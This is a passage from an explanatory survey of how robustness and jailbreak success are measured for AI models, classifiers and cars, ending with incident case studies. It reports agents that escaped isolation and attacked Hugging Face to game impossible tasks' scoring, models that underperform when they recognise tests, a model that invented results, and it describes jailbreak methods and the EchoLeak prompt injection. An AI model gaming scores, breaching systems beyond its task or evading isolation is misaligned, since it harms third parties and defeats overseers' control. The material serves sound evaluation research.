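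Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. An attack that rewrote the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception, which wraps the request in a story, succeeded 32% of the time with one answer. When both were allowed up to five answers, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The rewriting attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the smaller number of answers may not explain its whole decline.

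The ranking of *models* was much more stable. These averages over the eight attacks follow from the study's results.

| Model | Refusal-word check | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.8% | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 73.5% | 17.8% | 23.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86.8% | 27.5% | 47.3% |

All three methods put the models in the same order, but a tester who ran only one attack could have reached a different conclusion. Under PAIR, in which another language model revises the request over several rounds, Llama 2 was the most vulnerable of the three models according to the trained classifier (60%) and the least vulnerable according to the Qwen3 judge (8%).

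Nguyen and colleagues then sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times without any jailbreak. On a single try, none had succeeded under any of the three methods. After 100 tries, the success rate was 100% under the refusal-word check, 80% under the trained classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. An informal manual check gave about 42%. The model therefore sometimes complies with requests it usually refuses, but the success rate under the refusal-word check is more than twice the rate found by hand.

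A judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, it has a 39.5% chance of reporting at least one false jailbreak in 50 harmless answers. A judge that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be useless for a test with thousands of attempts.

### One attack with many settings

Most attacks have settings, such as the number of rounds or the style of persuasion, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional scores. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is above the average:

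$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is zero if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if most of them barely work. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one setting breaks. With 𝒱 for the settings tested, S(v) for the requests that setting v breaks and 𝒫 for all the requests,

$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal V}S(v)\right|}{|\mathcal P|}$$

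Researchers tested two attacks on 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR had nine settings, each combining one of three persuasion styles with one, two or three rounds. Bijection learning, which teaches the model a code and sends the request in it, had 36 settings.

| Attack and model | Best setting | Average setting | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
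| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Union Coverage is 18 to 33 percentage points above the best single setting in every case. Maple and colleagues argue that the best single setting understates the danger because an attacker can switch settings when one fails. This is their reply to the objection that the best result is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do.

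This reply is convincing, but the gap between the combined result and a single setting has two possible causes. Different settings may succeed on different requests, or the 36 settings together may succeed more often simply because they give the attacker 36 tries. Maple and colleagues didn't compare the combined result with repeating the best setting 36 times, so their figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

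VSM depends heavily on which settings the tester includes. On Mistral 7B, the six most successful settings of bijection learning average a 66% success rate, which would give a VSM of 0.19 instead of 0.80. By the paper's definition, those six leave all 26 letters unchanged, so the attack worked best when it didn't disguise the request. A tester who dropped the weak settings would make the same attack look far more consistent.

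The choice of attack also determines which of two models looks safer. Mistral 7B resisted PAIR slightly better than Qwen3 0.6B did but was much more vulnerable to bijection learning, whether measured by the best setting or by Union Coverage. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal after 1,000 attempts. Under ADV-LLM, the attack success rate was 75.2% for GPT-4.1-mini and 100% for Llama 3.1 8B. Under Jailbreak-R1, it was almost 100% for GPT-4.1-mini and 98.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. The model behind ADV-LLM had trained on an earlier Llama, which may explain its success against Llama 3.1 8B.

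### Task performance needs a search too

Measuring worst-case performance usually doesn't require a judgment call. A sign classifier's answer can be compared with the correct label, and AgentDojo's code can check whether an agent paid a bill. Open-ended questions are an exception. Cao and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge in their study of badly worded requests.

Searching for bad inputs is no easier when the answer can be checked. Longer searches sharply lowered both the accuracy of Adversarial Logit Pairing under attack and Llama 2 70B's worst-wording score. The formula for repeated attempts also applies here, with rewordings of a question in place of attempts at a harmful request.

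Image researchers have long combined attacks, as AutoAttack does, so one minus the robust accuracy they report is a form of Union Coverage. A tester who compares that figure with the success rate of a single jailbreak setting is comparing a thorough search with a limited one.

Task scores also depend on what counts as the system and what counts as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One set measures the service a customer gets, so it includes answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 declined. The other measures the model alone and counts every refusal as a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a task score loses its meaning if developers included the test questions in the training data, even when the tester repeats the same procedure.

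### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The task score and the attack score have to describe the same system, including its version, randomness settings and any safeguards around the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack's success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, and the same attack never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. A task score from the coding environment and an attack score from the graphical interface would therefore describe different systems.

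A fair test also gives attackers equal knowledge and resources against every system, whether they are trying to elicit wrong answers or harmful ones. Those resources include the computation used to prepare prompts as well as the number of answers. The prompts themselves should usually differ between systems, because the hardest wordings for one model are seldom the hardest for another. NIST similarly says that security tests have to keep adapting because real attackers tailor their methods to particular targets.

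The number of attempts per test case and the rule for combining them have to match too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate, and stating what the tester does when an attack succeeds early. Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating the unchanged request as many times as the attack is allowed to try, which shows how much of the attack's success comes from repetition alone. Testers also need enough separate test cases, because with 50 requests, a measured rate of 64% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

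Finally, testers need a written definition of success and evidence that they can recognise it. They should check that the requests on the list are harmful, then have people label a sample of answers from each system and each attack. The sample should include answers that the judge marked as harmless, to show how much harm it missed. If the test combines many attempts, testers should validate the combined result as well as the individual verdicts. Saving every prompt and answer would let other researchers apply a different judge or count the attempts differently. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their comparison because the saved data from earlier work wasn't detailed enough.

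## What deployed systems show

A jailbreak that works in a laboratory harms nobody until someone uses it on a real product, nothing stops the result, and the result does damage. The risk from any one kind of harm is therefore a product of four factors:

$$\text{risk}=P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})\times P(\text{unstopped}\mid\text{success})\times\text{damage}$$

Adding this up over every kind of harm gives the total risk.

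Targeted harm elicitation estimates the second factor for the harms on the tester's list. For classifiers, worst-case performance sets an upper bound on that factor for every harm. For agents and chatbots, it is more relevant to the last two factors. An agent that finishes the user's task while hijacked gives the user less reason to step in, and a model that stays accurate on strange prompts can do more damage once someone has jailbroken it. Lost performance can also be the harm itself, as when an attacker disables a hospital's scheduling agent. Neither score measures how often people will attempt an attack.

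A system with a lower attack success rate can carry more risk than another if its monitoring stops fewer of the successful attacks. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on each of two assistants. On the first, 50 attacks (5%) succeed and monitoring stops half of those, which leaves 25 harmful outcomes. On the second, 200 attacks (20%) succeed but monitoring stops 90% of those, which leaves 20. The success rate also affects the number of attempts, since attackers who hear that an attack works will try it more often.

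### Choosing a classifier by expected damage

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, use three of these factors. They multiply the chance that an attack succeeds by the chance that it escapes detection and by the damage, which they assume is the same for every model. One of their examples is a filter that blocks copyrighted pictures from a website. The attacker has to alter a picture enough to fool the filter but not so much that a human moderator notices.

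Let d_i be the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier misread image i, and Ψ(d) the chance that a change of size d goes unnoticed. Then

$$P_{\text{damage}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Psi(d_i)$$

where an image that no attack could break adds nothing. If Ψ is 1 for every change within the budget and 0 for every larger one, this is one minus robust accuracy. The usual score thus assumes that nobody would ever notice a change of 8/255 and that everybody would notice a slightly larger one.

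They compared four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 200 images, using three attack methods at eight budgets each. Any wrong label counted as a success.

| Classifier | Attack success at 2/255 | Attack success at 8/255 | Estimated chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Engstrom | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Rice | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Carmon | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

The Engstrom classifier looks more robust than the Rice classifier at the smaller budget and less robust at the larger one. The contradiction is limited, because the two differ by only eight images at one budget and twelve at the other, and the Carmon classifier is the most robust at both. Klemenc and Trittenbach also recorded the smallest change that fooled each classifier on any image, and by that measure Rice was the most robust. This measure is a poor basis for choosing a classifier, because it depends on a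 single image and shrinks as the tester adds images.

Estimating the chance of damage doesn't require choosing a budget, but it does require a value for Ψ, which the experiment had no human moderators to supply. Klemenc and Trittenbach instead assumed that people notice changes about as readily as the four classifiers do on average. Nothing in the experiment supports that assumption, and it makes each classifier's estimated risk depend on which others are in the comparison. The estimates of 0.44 and 0.43 are so close that a different assumption could easily put Engstrom ahead of Rice.

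### When fooling a detector doesn't fool the car

A car has more chances to recover from an error than a website filter does, because its camera sees each sign many times. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding a stop sign from a car's object detector makes the car drive through it. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three published attacks and filmed them beside a real road from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often four detectors missed each sign at each distance, and fed those rates into a driving simulator that ran complete tracking, planning and braking software.

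The detectors missed the altered signs in 5% to 71% of frames, depending on the attack and the detector. But at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, the simulated car always stopped for an altered sign if it would have stopped for an ordinary one.

The car keeps track of a sign once it has detected it in several frames in a row, and forgets it only after missing it in several more. To cause a violation, an attack therefore has to work just before the car must brake, which at 30 mph is about 15 metres from the sign. The detector YOLO v3 still recognised one of the altered signs in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away.

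The attack also accounts for little of the highest figure, 71.2% for the older detector YOLO v2. That figure is an average over nine distance ranges, and YOLO v2 couldn't detect even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 metres away. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work best at the distances that matter for braking. The table shows how often the detector missed the sign and how often the car ran it, with ten runs for each speed.

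| Attack and detector | Speed | Original: frames missed | Original: violations | Redesigned: frames missed | Redesigned: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 71.2% | 0% | 87.8% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 53.3% | 0% | 70.4% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 41.0% | 0% | 62.3% | 100% |

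At 25 mph, one attack with a miss rate of 71.2% caused no violations, while another with a miss rate of 70.4% caused them in four out of ten runs. The average miss rate is therefore a poor predictor of whether the car will stop. Attacks aimed at the car's behaviour rather than at the detector were much more successful, so zero violations under the original attacks didn't prove the car safe.

The original results also depended on the rest of the car. With gentler braking, a car travelling at 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, so it has to recognise the sign sooner. One of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The original attacks that hid pedestrians did far more harm than those that hid stop signs, with collisions in about 47% of simulated runs.

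### Tests on commercial cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested the same three kinds of attack on four commercially available cars. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns on public models and hoped they would also work on the cars. The cars drove at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. The brands tested accounted for about a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023.

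Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two, which involved stop signs and the same car, succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on models they hadn't been designed for.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
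|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best published results was the only one that never worked. Three failures in a row are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that worked on a random half of runs would still have a one in eight chance of failing all three. But 28 such results make it unlikely that these attacks work reliably on most cars. Attackers who could study a particular car might do better, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistently fooling one commercial system in real driving conditions.

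Part of the explanation may be memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign that they had seen for only one second, even if it then disappeared for a minute, and forgot it only once they had driven past its position. Hiding a sign from such a car requires fooling it at every moment when it could store the sign. Faking a sign requires fooling it only once. If the approach contains m such moments and an attack works at each with probability x, independently of the others, then

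$$P(\text{sign hidden})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{false sign shown})=1-(1-x)^m$$

If x is 50% and there are five moments, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. In practice, a pattern that fools the camera at one moment probably tends to fool it at the next, which would bring the two rates closer together.

Applying a version of this model to the SIB attack reversed which form of the attack appeared more effective. When the attackers knew the detector's inner workings, hiding a sign succeeded in 87.1% of frames, about three times the rate for faking one. After allowing for memory, the estimated success rates were 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. These figures come from measurements on public detectors because the researchers didn't try fake signs on the cars.

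This affects both ways of scoring robustness. Hiding a sign makes the car fail at its task, while faking one makes it report what the attacker chose. For any car with this kind of memory, a tester who scores single frames will overstate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of fake ones. Testing the whole car corrects the estimate of the attack's success but leaves out the last two factors in the risk formula. These cars display signs to a human driver, who may see the real sign through the windscreen.

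### Forecasting rare failures

Unlike road signs, chatbots raise a problem of scale. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%. Yet a test with 1,000 requests would almost certainly find none.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from small tests. They start from the fact that a request which the model refuses today may still have a small chance, p, of getting a harmful answer. They measure p for each test request and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Among the most dangerous requests, the scores tend to follow

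$$\ln\frac{1}{n}=a\,\psi_n+b$$

where ψ_n is the score that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger n. This complements Feng and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts, which predicts what happens when an attacker sends the same request more often. Here the attacker sends more *different* requests.

Researchers tested the method on Claude models with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability in 86% of cases. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the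 scores.

Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the most dangerous request would work more than half the time.

The "deployment" in these experiments was a larger batch of requests from the same source as the test, and the simulated attackers didn't change their approach when the model refused. The method therefore accounts for a larger number of requests but not for attackers who adapt. It also works only for a harm the tester has specified, because someone has to decide which answers count as harmful before measuring p.

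A list of named harms can miss some of the harms a model produces. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) reports that, in a current model, prompts in languages other than English produced harms that English benchmarks didn't catch.

Even for a harm on the list, a test that finds no failures may be weak evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model's harm rate is p or half of p, and then sees no harmful answers to n independent prompts. The odds in favour of the higher rate fall by a factor of

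$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

A well-known benchmark has 520 prompts. With that many prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7% if p is 1%, but only to about 44% if p is 0.1%. The benchmark can therefore give useful evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

Kaur also shows why a high attack success rate isn't enough to make a test informative. Testers can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones with an attack that works on 90% of attempts against both, but they can after only a few tries if it works on 90% of attempts against dangerous models and 10% against safe ones.

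### Checking test results against real traffic

OpenAI has compared forecasts of its models' behaviour with what the models did after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted misbehaviour in these replies and, later, in conversations with the released model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving users about tool use.

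The study compared simulated conversations with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests are the closest thing in the study to targeted harm elicitation, because they look for named harms with prompts selected for difficulty. For prohibited content whose frequency had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases, the simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

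This is the best available evidence on the predictive validity of a harm test, and it is discouraging for anyone who uses such a score as a forecast. But most ChatGPT users aren't attackers, so the outcome mainly measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. A test with difficult prompts might still predict how well the model resists attack. Williams and colleagues accept that difficult prompts remain necessary for finding rare and severe failures, since a failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

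For GPT-5.4, the new method's estimates of how often misbehaviour would occur were no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the system that generated the simulated replies and the one that serves real users.

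They also asked a model to judge whether conversations were tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, which could distort task scores as easily as harm scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that models sometimes underperform in evaluations and that benchmark results alone don't reliably predict behaviour in use.

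### What three incidents reveal

Real incidents add evidence of harms that someone caused or could have caused. The table sorts three incidents by which score could have revealed the risk in advance.

| Incident | Outside attacker | Task performance under attack | Targeted harm elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Possible, but none known | Unlikely to warn | Could warn, if the test covered the whole product |
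| Espionage with Claude Code (2025) | Yes, the users themselves | Unlikely to warn | Could warn, if the test included disguised requests |
| Break-in at Hugging Face (2026) | No | Could warn only if tests included impossible tasks and counted side effects as failures | Could warn only if tests looked for harm that nobody requested |

EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, meant that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft's office assistant leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. The assistant could leak data and still answer the user's question, so a test of task completion might have missed the flaw. An AgentDojo-style test with data theft as the attacker's goal could have found it, but only if the test included the product's connections to email and files. In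 terms of the risk formula, success was possible but there were no known attempts.

AI laboratories' threat reports describe misuse by people who get round a model's refusals. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded with a small number. The attackers disguised the purpose of the work and split it into tasks that looked harmless on their own, so a test made up of openly harmful requests could have missed the danger. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes slowed the attackers down by inventing results, such as passwords that didn't work, so a model with better worst-case performance might have helped them more.

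The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fits neither score. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Its figures are approximate, partly because it had to rely on error-prone AI tools to read the enormous records.

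The agents attacked other systems without being asked to, so the first factor in the formula, an attempt by an attacker, came from the system under test. Targeted harm elicitation usually measures whether a person can get a system to cause harm, and resistance to jailbreaks or injected instructions wouldn't have helped here. A score for completed tasks would have been worse than useless, since the agents were trying to get a passing score. The impossible tasks resembled the difficult inputs that worst-case tests look for, though no one had chosen them for that reason. A test that gave agents such tasks and counted any intrusion into other systems as a failure might have given a warning.

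Better monitoring could also have lowered the third factor. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 that agents were using an improvised message board to move through its network. Staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, so the alert didn't prevent the harm.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) collected 52 publicly reported incidents from 2016 to January 2026 and judged that safeguards around the model, such as limits on its tools, could have fully prevented 40 of them. That count is probably optimistic, because the paper argues for such safeguards and the right safeguard is easier to identify after an incident than before.

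### Why incident counts can't settle the question

Reported incidents are a biased sample. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index counts of 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and argues that both are severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires them to report only serious cases. A laboratory's threat report can include only the misuse it detected. Security researchers look for flaws that make good demonstrations, and an agent that performs badly under attack without obvious signs may never appear in a database. The three incidents above are prominent cases, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

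The counts also lack denominators. If one assistant has 100 million users and ten reported incidents, while another has one million users and two incidents, the second has 20 times as many per user. A fair comparison would also require the number of people who attacked each one, which companies rarely publish.

No published study appears to have measured both scores on a range of systems and then compared them with later incidents. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a suitable measure, the correlation between how systems rank in a test and how they rank outside it, but it proposes this for industrial agents and does not test it. Applying the measure here would require several dozen systems, because a correlation among only ten depends too much on chance. Testers would have to score the same versions that people use, with the same safeguards, and companies would have to disclose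 incidents by a common rule.

Until such a study exists, the indirect evidence gives some support for using targeted tests to warn of deliberate attacks on agents and chatbots, because EchoLeak and the espionage campaign could both leave task performance intact. It doesn't support using either score to estimate how often harm will occur. In the driving studies, testing the whole car instead of its detector changed the conclusions, and results on OpenAI's difficult prompts were hardly any use for predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall. Neither body of evidence shows which score ranks systems more accurately by the harm they later cause.
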